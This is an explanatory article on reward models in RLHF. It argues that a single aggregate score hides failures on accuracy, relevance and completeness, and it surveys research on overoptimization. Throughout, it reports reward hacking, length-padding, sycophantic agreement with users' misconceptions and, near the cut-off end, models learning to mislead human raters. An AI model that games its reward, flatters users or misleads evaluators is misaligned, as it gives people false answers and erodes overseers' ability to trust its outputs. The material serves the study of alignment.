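# Fine-grained feedback as a remedy for failures that a single reward score hides

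## What is an aggregate reward model?

Fine-grained feedback is a way of training language models in which a person or another model marks what kind of error a response contains, where the error occurs, or both. The more common practice is to score the whole response with a single number. Researchers looked for an alternative because that number can rise during training while something it should reflect, such as factual accuracy, gets worse. Whether the alternative works involves several questions, because separate judgments may reveal a failure without reducing it, or reduce the listed failures without affecting those nobody thought to list.

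An aggregate reward model is a neural network that gives a language model's response a single score for overall quality. It learns this score from overall preferences, in which people say only which response is better. Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that OpenAI used in 2022 to turn GPT-3, a raw text predictor, into a model that follows instructions. In RLHF, the reward model learns from human judgments and then scores the outputs of the language model being trained. That language model, also a neural network, is called the "policy", the reinforcement-learning term for whatever chooses the next action, which here is the next token (a word or word fragment).

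### From human choices to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's procedure in detail. The models are long obsolete, but the method for building the reward model is still standard. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) gives the same architecture and essentially the same loss.

OpenAI's team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to prompts. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers to produce a starting model. For each prompt in the next stage, the team sampled several responses, mostly from the starting model, and a contractor ranked between four and nine of them. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. This ranking stage used about 33,000 prompts.

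The reward model starts as a copy of a fine-tuned language model. Engineers replace the last layer, which predicts tokens, with one that outputs a single number. The reward model can be smaller than the policy; Ouyang and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters even for their 175-billion-parameter policy.

To get from "this one is better" to a number, RLHF borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength, and that observed preferences reflect those strengths with some noise. Elo ratings in chess rest on the same model, as *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) points out, adding that it has well-documented problems. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a labeler prefers response $a$ to response $b$ is then

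$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$, the sigmoid function, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the pairwise loss, averaged over all comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,\text{winner}) - r(x,\text{loser})\big)$$

If the reward model gives the winner 2 and the loser 1, its predicted probability for the labeler's choice is 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If it reverses the scores, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31, and the next training step pushes the scores towards the right order. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same results as 2 and 1 because only the gap enters the formula, so a reward of 1.4 has meaning only in comparison with another response's score. For that reason, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all their scores so that the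 example answers the labelers had written averaged zero.

### What a comparison leaves out

Suppose someone asks why most coasts have two high tides a day. A long answer can contain false statements, include irrelevant material, or leave out half of the explanation, and these faults have little to do with each other. Accuracy, relevance and completeness are sub-objectives, the qualities that the overall score should cover.

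Response A explains both tidal bulges, the one facing the Moon and the one on the far side, but falsely claims that the Sun has no effect on the tides. Response B contains no false statements, but it explains only the bulge facing the Moon, and its second paragraph is about tidal power stations. The labeler prefers A.

The dataset now records only that A beat B, not that A won on completeness and relevance despite its mistake about the Sun. The loss contains only the scores of A and B, so training pushes up the score of A as a whole, including its false sentence. A labeler who picked A for its friendlier tone would have produced the same data point.

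A reward model trained on a great many overall comparisons can still learn to penalise false statements, if labelers mark them down often enough. There is some evidence that this happens. In tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summarising, Ouyang and colleagues found made-up information in 21% of their trained models' outputs, against 41% for GPT-3. Part of that gain may come from the example answers used in training and not from the reward model, since the comparison is between the fully trained models and the original GPT-3. Still, training on overall preferences doesn't rule out progress on a sub-objective that isn't in the loss.

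Nobody can read off how much a falsehood lowers the reward, and the labelers may not agree on how much it should. In the OpenAI project, labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training group with 70% accuracy. Some of that disagreement is presumably carelessness, and some presumably comes from careful people weighing accuracy against completeness differently, but a bare preference looks the same in both cases. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), the paper that made the case for splitting up the reward, cites earlier research in which annotators struggled to compare texts reliably when the texts mixed several kinds of error, a problem the tides example shows in mild form.

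The instructions to labelers also matter. Ouyang and colleagues say they prioritized helpfulness when gathering training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in their final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". Labelers might well prefer A under the first instruction and B under the second. For the evaluation, they also marked separately whether a response hallucinated, failed to follow the instruction or contained any of several kinds of harmful content, but the loss that trained the reward model had no term for these finer labels.

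### Training the policy against the score

With the reward model in place, the human part is over. The policy writes responses to a fresh set of prompts (about 31,000 in the OpenAI project), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity to maximise is the score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

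$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to response $y$, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the same probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strict the penalty is. If training has made a response ten times as likely as it was at the start, the deduction is about 2.3 times $\beta$. The average of the logarithm over the policy's responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, so the deduction is usually called the "KL penalty". It is meant to stop the policy from over-optimising an imperfect reward model. But it depends only on how far the policy has moved from the starting model, so it penalises a drift towards false statements no more than an equally large drift towards true ones.

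Two algorithms for the adjustment step are common in this literature. One is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses an extra network, the value model, to predict how much reward a half-written response will receive, and reinforces the tokens that turn out better than predicted. PPO also limits each update by "clipping", which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set ratio, moving it further in that direction brings no extra gain.

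Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value model, which is typically about as large as the policy and so takes substantial memory and compute to run. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in that paper), subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and reinforces the responses that score above zero. If every response in the group gets the same reward, only the drift penalty provides a training signal. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes this for maths problems that all or none of the sampled answers solve.

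In its basic form, GRPO reinforces or discourages every token in a response equally. If answer A about the tides scores above its group's average, training reinforces the sentence denying the Sun's influence as strongly as the correct explanation around it. PPO can in principle give tokens different credit through its value model, but the reward usually arrives only at the last token, and *DeepSeekMath* notes that this makes it hard to train a value model that is accurate at each position.

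### Learning one number, or adding one up

There is a second way to end up with a single number, and people often run it together with the first. Instead of asking which response is better overall, a developer can score accuracy, relevance and completeness separately and then add the scores. Xiao and Zhu write the general formula as

$$r_{\text{combine}} = \sum_{k} w_k \, r_k(x,y)$$

where each $r_k$ is a separate reward model and $w_k$ is its weight, and they give factual accuracy plus completeness as an example. The result is a summed reward. The list of separate scores before the addition is the response's reward profile, and the formula that collapses the list is the aggregation rule. With invented scores between 0 and 1, the two answers about the tides might look like this:

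| | Accuracy | Relevance | Completeness | Equal weights | Accuracy counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Response B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

With equal weights, A wins, and the policy in training receives only the scores 2.3 and 2.0, much as it would from an aggregate reward model. But the first column shows that A has an accuracy problem, and anyone who disagrees with the result can change a weight to get a different one. An aggregate reward model allows neither, because no reward profile exists during its training or use, and its weights are only implied by the labelers' choices.

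When separate rewards are summed, the policy is trained only on the total, which can obscure a failure on one of them, but the developer can still see that failure in the individual scores. An aggregate reward model produces only one score, so the developer can't see the failure either unless someone measures accuracy another way.

A combination of several reward models isn't always a summed reward in this sense. The same formula from Xiao and Zhu also covers ensembles, where each $r_k$ is a model of overall quality trained on a different slice of the data. Averaging those models may give a steadier estimate of the overall score, but it gives no information on accuracy or completeness.

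### Reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when optimisation raises the reward while the outcome people wanted gets worse. A common example is a boat in a racing game that circles endlessly to collect power-ups instead of following the course. Xiao and Zhu compare reward hacking to a pupil copying homework answers from the internet because finished homework earns praise.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Take a true reward, which captures what people want, and a proxy reward, which is what training optimises. The pair is "hackable" if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. In symbols, with $J(\pi)$ for the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns, there exist $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

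$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Their example is a robot that can clean three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy reward gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the bedroom or kitchen, a robot that cleans only the attic outscores one that cleans the other two rooms by 1 to 0, although the owner would score them 1 to 2. This reversal makes the pair of proxy and true rewards hackable. No such reversal is possible if the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and omits only the kitchen, so an omission doesn't always make a proxy hackable. A proxy that includes every room can still be hackable if its weights are wrong. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, but the proxy gives 1 for each, cleaning the attic and bedroom beats cleaning the kitchen on the proxy (2 to 1) but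 loses on true value (2.5 to 3). If the rooms stand for sub-objectives, this last case is a summed reward with a complete list but bad weights.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies that choose their actions by probability, as language models do, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or be useless, because one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value. Useful, imperfect proxies that are unhackable do exist when the set of policies is finite, a theorem that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates with a corrected condition. The proofs cover finite, idealised environments, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". A proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders, but training may never go near those policies, so they write that hackability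 is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a later definition that is easier to check in experiments. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the 2022 version. In RLHF, the natural base policy is the starting model, which is also the reference for the KL penalty.

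Under both definitions, a drop in accuracy is not by itself reward hacking, unless accuracy alone is the true reward. If the person asking about the tides would accept one wrong remark about the Sun in exchange for a full explanation, then a policy's shift from answers like B to answers like A is a good trade. Calling the shift hacking requires a judgment, made independently of the reward, that the answers got worse overall.

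## How can the overall score rise while one sub-objective gets worse?

When several qualities feed into one number, gains on some of them can outweigh a loss on another. Take two answers, each scored from 0 to 1 on three sub-objectives that count equally:

| | Factuality | Relevance | Completeness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even answer | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Lopsided answer | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

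Compared with the even answer, the lopsided one scores 0.40 lower on relevance and 0.25 higher on each of the other two objectives. Its average is 0.03 higher, so training favours it even though most of it is off topic. This small margin can still have a large effect on training because GRPO divides each score's distance from the group average by the spread of scores in the group. If the group held only these two answers, a gap ten times as wide would have the same effect.

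An aggregate reward model implicitly trades off one sub-objective against others. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the policy can still exploit the weights when they are set explicitly, as in a summed reward.

### Failure or fair trade?

An answer that scores higher overall but lower on one sub-objective isn't necessarily worse. Some readers would accept a drop in relevance for a fuller and more accurate explanation, as in the tides example, and in that case the drop doesn't need fixing.

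The drop is a failure if relevance has a minimum that other scores can't make up for. Weighted sums are bad at enforcing such a minimum. Suppose relevance must reach 0.5. An answer with 0.49 for relevance and perfect scores elsewhere should then lose to one with 0.50 for relevance and zeros elsewhere. A weighted sum would rank them that way only if relevance had more than 99% of the weight.

An alternative is to make the minimum a constraint, so that training maximises the other scores only among policies that meet it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes an existing method of this type, constrained PPO, which typically turns the constraint into a penalty and adjusts its size during training. *Correlated Proxies* argues that using constraints only shifts the difficulty to choosing them.

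Even without a minimum, the drop is a failure if the reward's weights differ from what people value. The lopsided answer scores higher overall if relevance has less than about 38% of the weight and the rest is split evenly. If people would give relevance 40%, the lopsided answer is worth only 0.69 to them, and a reward with equal weights ranks the wrong answer first.

Wrong weights often do no harm, though. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes, none of them language models, on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar control and a video game. Four of the nine rewards had the right goals but the wrong weights, and they recorded a drop in true reward for only one of those four. However, one weighting they counted as harmless, in the video game, began to do harm when they trained the agent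 for longer.

The reward can also include the right objectives with the right weights but measure one of them badly. A factuality score of 0.95 might reflect a confident tone that labelers took for accuracy. In one of Pan and colleagues' traffic simulations, the goal was short commutes, but the reward measured average speed. The larger policies learned to stop cars on the on-ramp so that highway traffic never had to slow down for them. Average speed rose, while the people on the ramp stayed stuck. Of the four rewards that Pan and colleagues put in this category, three led to lower true reward, though one of those three simply left out a cost term.

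When a lopsided answer scores too high, the fix may be to change the weights on the sub-objectives or to measure them better. An aggregate reward model makes it hard to tell which is needed, because it gives only the overall score.

### Whose weights does the reward model learn?

An aggregate reward model learns its weights from labelers, who don't all weigh the qualities the same way. Suppose 60% of them weigh the three qualities equally, so they prefer the lopsided answer, which scores 0.73 to the even answer's 0.70. The other 40% give relevance 60% of the weight, so they prefer the even answer, 0.70 to 0.56. Averaged over all labelers, the even answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.66. But each labeler reports only which answer they prefer, so the dataset shows the lopsided answer winning 60–40, and the reward model learns to score it higher.

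Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the labeler was or which instructions they had. They prove that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average probability that a labeler prefers it to another response.

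The Borda count ignores how strongly people prefer one response to another, and it depends on which other responses are in the dataset. We can add a third, thin answer that scores 0.50, 0.70 and 0.50. Everyone prefers the even answer to the thin one, but the 40% who care most about relevance also prefer the thin answer to the lopsided one. The even answer now beats the lopsided one 40% of the time and the thin one 100% of the time, for a Borda count of 0.7. The lopsided answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, for a count of 0.6. The even answer now scores higher, although nobody's preferences have changed.

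The effect isn't always this bad. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if disagreement is distributed the same way for every response, the learned ranking matches average utility. The two can differ when people disagree much more about some responses than others. The researchers also prove that in general no method can recover average utility from comparisons alone. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related result that identifying the types of labeler in the pool requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise choices. OpenAI's contractors ranked several responses at a time, but the pairwise loss treats each comparison separately.

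*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) repeats the Borda result but also relays a caution about the voting analogy. An election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model has a vast range of possible outputs and changes as data comes in.

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied the problem using a dataset from Anthropic. Labelers had chosen the more helpful response in half of the dataset and the less harmful one in the other half. The team trained reward models on each half and on both halves combined, then tested the models on pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into producing harmful content.

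| Training labels | Scored the harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The mixed model still gives the harmful answer the higher score 25% of the time, because that answer is usually also the more "helpful" one. To fix this, the team used a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each response. When they used the pessimistic end of that range, the rate fell to 13%, and accuracy on helpfulness slipped only to 66%. They acknowledge that one could instead train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness, but only if someone has recorded which question each labeler was answering. The experiment dates from 2023 and tested only the reward models, not policies trained on them.

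### Why training pulls qualities apart

In ordinary answers, good qualities tend to occur together. A careful writer is usually accurate, relevant and complete, and may also write longer answers. A reward model trained on such answers can predict preferences quite well by relying on whichever of these features is easiest to detect. But the policy then produces answers unlike the ones the reward model learned from, and these can have the easily detected feature without the others.

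*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) distinguishes two versions of this problem. In the milder one, the reward is true quality plus random noise. If quality and noise vary equally and follow bell curves, only half of any rise in the score comes from better quality. True quality therefore keeps rising with optimisation, but by less than the score.

True quality falls only if something else goes wrong. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. The policy will then keep adding text past the point where it helps.

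Training is also likely to produce the easy improvements first, because it can only reinforce what appears in the policy's samples, and an extra paragraph appears far more often than a hard fact that the policy rarely gets right. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length.

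Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, treat this as a budget problem, following a 1991 result in economics about workers who shift their effort towards tasks the employer can measure. A fixed amount of effort goes to several qualities, with diminishing returns on each. The weight that drives the effort on quality $i$ is

$$\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\, w_i$$

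where $w_i$ is what the quality is worth to people, $r_i$ is its weight in the reward (zero if the reward omits it), and $\lambda$ says how far the reward, as opposed to what people want, drives behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that a quality missing from the reward never gets more effort than it would ideally get, and that the overall result falls short of the ideal.

Because total effort is fixed, a sub-objective that the reward overvalues can still get too little effort if another is overvalued more. This contradicts their claim that any overvalued sub-objective gets too much. Suppose three sub-objectives are worth the same to people, and the reward gives the first three times its true weight, gives the second 1.1 times, and omits the third. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and returns that grow with the square root of effort, the first gets 75% of the effort, the second 21% and the third 5%. The second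 gets well under the third of the effort it would get if the reward matched what people value.

Wang and Huang's theorem compares the outcome with an ideal division of effort, not with the policy before training, so it doesn't show that training makes the omitted quality worse. An older theorem does show this, but it requires stronger assumptions.

### When the reward omits a quality altogether

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proposes a model in which people care about $L$ attributes of the world, and more of each is better. The reward covers only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so lowering one always makes room to raise another. The optimiser continues until the reward reaches its maximum.

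Under these assumptions, if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimiser could get a higher reward by lowering it a little and using the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, so the process would not have settled yet.

A second theorem gives a separate condition under which people end up worse off overall. The condition is roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad on balance. If this holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any incomplete reward eventually takes people's utility below any given level.

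Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the limit is that their squares can't add up to more than 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, the two that are easier to measure. With invented starting values, and a minimum of zero for each attribute, one possible path looks like this:

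| | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Peak | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the optimiser helps, because revenue and engagement are scarce and shifting resources to them does more good than harm. Eventually diversity and well-being become scarcer, and further shifts do more harm than good, but the reward keeps rising as diversity and well-being fall to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore suggest rewarding whatever currently matters most, optimising for a short step, and then choosing again. They prove that each short step helps, as long as the optimiser wastes nothing.

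Language models fit these assumptions only loosely. Relevance can't fall below "completely irrelevant", which limits the damage, although such an answer may be worthless. The qualities also don't always compete, since deleting a false digression makes an answer both more accurate and more relevant. And developers normally stop training, or constrain the policy with a KL penalty, long before the reward reaches its maximum. The theorem is therefore better evidence of the direction an incomplete reward pushes the policy than of how far the policy will move.

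Wang and Huang argue that omissions from evaluation become harder to avoid as models gain tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and each pair can go wrong in ways that neither tool does alone. If developers' spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of qualities they check shrinks towards zero.

### Overoptimization curves

The same rise and fall appears in real training runs. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the classic measurements in 2022, using models of the GPT-3 generation. Having people judge the policy repeatedly would have been too expensive, so the team used a reward model instead. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's instruction-following project, treated its scores as the truth, and called it the "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million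 and 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

The team then optimised a policy against each proxy, either with PPO or with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

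Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score climbs at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. The formulas imply that the gold score peaks partway to the distance at which the whole gain is lost, 50% of the way for best-of-$n$ and 37% for reinforcement learning. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

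Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

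The pattern also appears in methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for ground truth.

How much data a given amount of optimisation needs remained unclear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

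$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use up. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles $\log M$, so it raises the ceiling on the gain by about 41%. Past that ceiling, letting the policy drift further brings no more real improvement and risks overoptimisation.

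*Correlated Proxies* approaches the limit from the quality of the reward. If $r$ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

with both gains in standard deviations. The $\chi^2$ divergence is a measure of drift that rises much faster than KL when the policy produces text the starting model would almost never write. With a correlation of 0.8, the proxy gain has to exceed $0.6\sqrt{\chi^2}$ before the formula guarantees any true gain. With 0.95, it has to exceed only $0.31\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

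In the paper's language-model experiment, which again used a larger reward model in place of the true reward, the starting policy scored 16.4. Unrestrained optimisation lowered the score to 9.2. The best KL penalty gave 16.8 and the best $\chi^2$ penalty 16.9, a difference smaller than the variation between the KL runs. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same idea by training the policy against a set of rewards that correlate well enough with the true one.

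True quality doesn't always peak and then fall when the reward is imperfect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that if a reward is too high by the same amount for every answer, it still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the best one by that reward does no harm. The paper also cites an analysis in which true quality can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

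In these language-model experiments, the gold score that stands in for the truth is itself a single overall judgment, from a larger reward model or from GPT-4. The curves can show when the gold score starts to fall, but not whether accuracy, relevance or completeness caused the fall, or whether one of them had been getting worse while the gold score was still rising.

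## Do overall preference scores miss particular failures in practice?

Between 2023 and 2026, several research groups measured individual qualities alongside overall scores, and OpenAI has described two cases from its own products. The 2023 and 2024 experiments used models that are now obsolete, but researchers have since studied some of the same questions with newer models and data.

### Factual errors and a confident tone

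In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) compared overall ratings with separate judgments of ten error types, including factual errors, irrelevance, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, some written by people and the rest by four language models. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked each type of error as present or absent.

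A regression then estimated how much each error lowered the overall rating. Refusals lowered it the most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information from the prompt lowered it much less. Four of the ten error types had no measurable effect, but they were so rare that there was little data to estimate their effects.

The low weight on factual errors could mean that raters noticed the false statements but didn't mind them much, or that they never noticed them. A second experiment suggests that raters missed many of them. The team used hidden instructions to make the models write in a cautious or an authoritative tone, and the team itself checked a sample of the answers.

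| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

These crowdworkers were asked whether each response was factually incorrect, not just for a general impression, and were told to check on Wikipedia or Google. Even so, they reported errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did for ordinary answers, and less than a tenth as often for authoritative ones.

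The researchers admit they weren't strictly unbiased judges. They also checked only about 60 answers per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three answers. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers is much too large for the small sample to explain.

Raters also had trouble keeping the error types apart. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some texts that answered a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though being irrelevant doesn't make a statement false. Going through the error checklist also influenced raters' overall scores, which followed the errors more closely than scores from people who never saw the list.

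### Longer answers

An aggregate reward can also rise while little changes except length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three sets of preferences. They grouped answers from before and after training by length, in 20-token bins, and compared rewards only within each bin, so that any remaining gain couldn't come from a shift to longer answers.

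The team also trained policies on a reward that depended only on length, which was highest at a chosen target and fell on either side. The last two columns below show how often each trained policy beat its starting model.

| Preference data | Average length in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (questions, human choices) | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
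| RLCD (dialogue, synthetic choices) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |
| Stack (technical questions, upvotes) | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the improvement in reward came from answers becoming more than twice as long, but a developer watching only the reward would have seen a healthy improvement. Length accounted for less of the improvement on Stack, partly because answers there were already close to the length limit.

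The win rates come from language models imitating human raters, and these models may themselves favour long answers. Longer answers can also be better. Singhal and colleagues found that picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model did worse than length-only training on all three datasets, so the training must have changed something besides length.

The team traced much of the problem to the reward models. When they balanced the WebGPT data so that length no longer predicted which response people preferred, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.72 to −0.13. But the reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. Another change to reward-model training halved the correlation without reducing accuracy, so the dependence on length isn't inevitable.

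Length bias persists, though. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) still lists length first among the five style biases it tries to correct. Training on written criteria can also lengthen answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting for length alone shifts optimisation pressure to other features correlated with quality, most likely expressed confidence and agreement with the user.

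### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's habit of seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a user's mistaken belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. A regression on these features predicted people's choices with 71% accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

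Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of whether a response was preferred. But no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness raised it too. The data therefore rewarded both honesty and agreement, which conflict when a user is wrong.

The team then took 266 common misconceptions and tested the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The model gave a convincing sycophantic answer, which agreed with the misconception, a higher score than a bare correction 95% of the time. That comparison is a little unfair because the bare correction gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Each sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts,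 so this result is better evidence of how highly sycophantic answers can score when selected this way than of how ordinary answers score.

Sharma and colleagues found that optimising against the reward model had mixed effects. One form of sycophancy, repeating a user's mistake without correcting it, became rarer with best-of-$n$ sampling but more common during reinforcement learning. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began.

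Two papers from 2026 suggest that human preferences are less to blame. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with users is often correct, because users are often right. They had a language model grade both how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less. HH-RLHF includes the data Sharma and colleagues used, Chatbot Arena is a public site where users vote between two chatbots' answers, and Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries.

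| User's claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In most cases, the two responses agreed with the user equally, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. The main exception was Chatbot Arena, whose voters favoured responses that endorsed invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a model can still learn harmful behaviour from harmless data. If most users in a dataset are right, raters will reward agreement for good reasons, but the model may learn to agree with users in general.

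In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three families of open models, using three benchmarks. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest overall increase after fine-tuning on example answers was 13.9 points, and it came mostly from a later stage that used automatically checkable rewards.

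These models learned from preferences directly, without a separate reward model, so the result doesn't show that aggregate reward models avoid the problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that even state-of-the-art reward models show sycophancy and overconfidence. The newer work suggests that preference training may preserve or strengthen a tendency that has another source, and that the size of the effect depends heavily on whose preferences the developer collects.

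### Wrong answers that look right

In some tasks, raters approve wrong answers because they can't spot the errors, and training can make this more common. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its choice, and the other to write programs.

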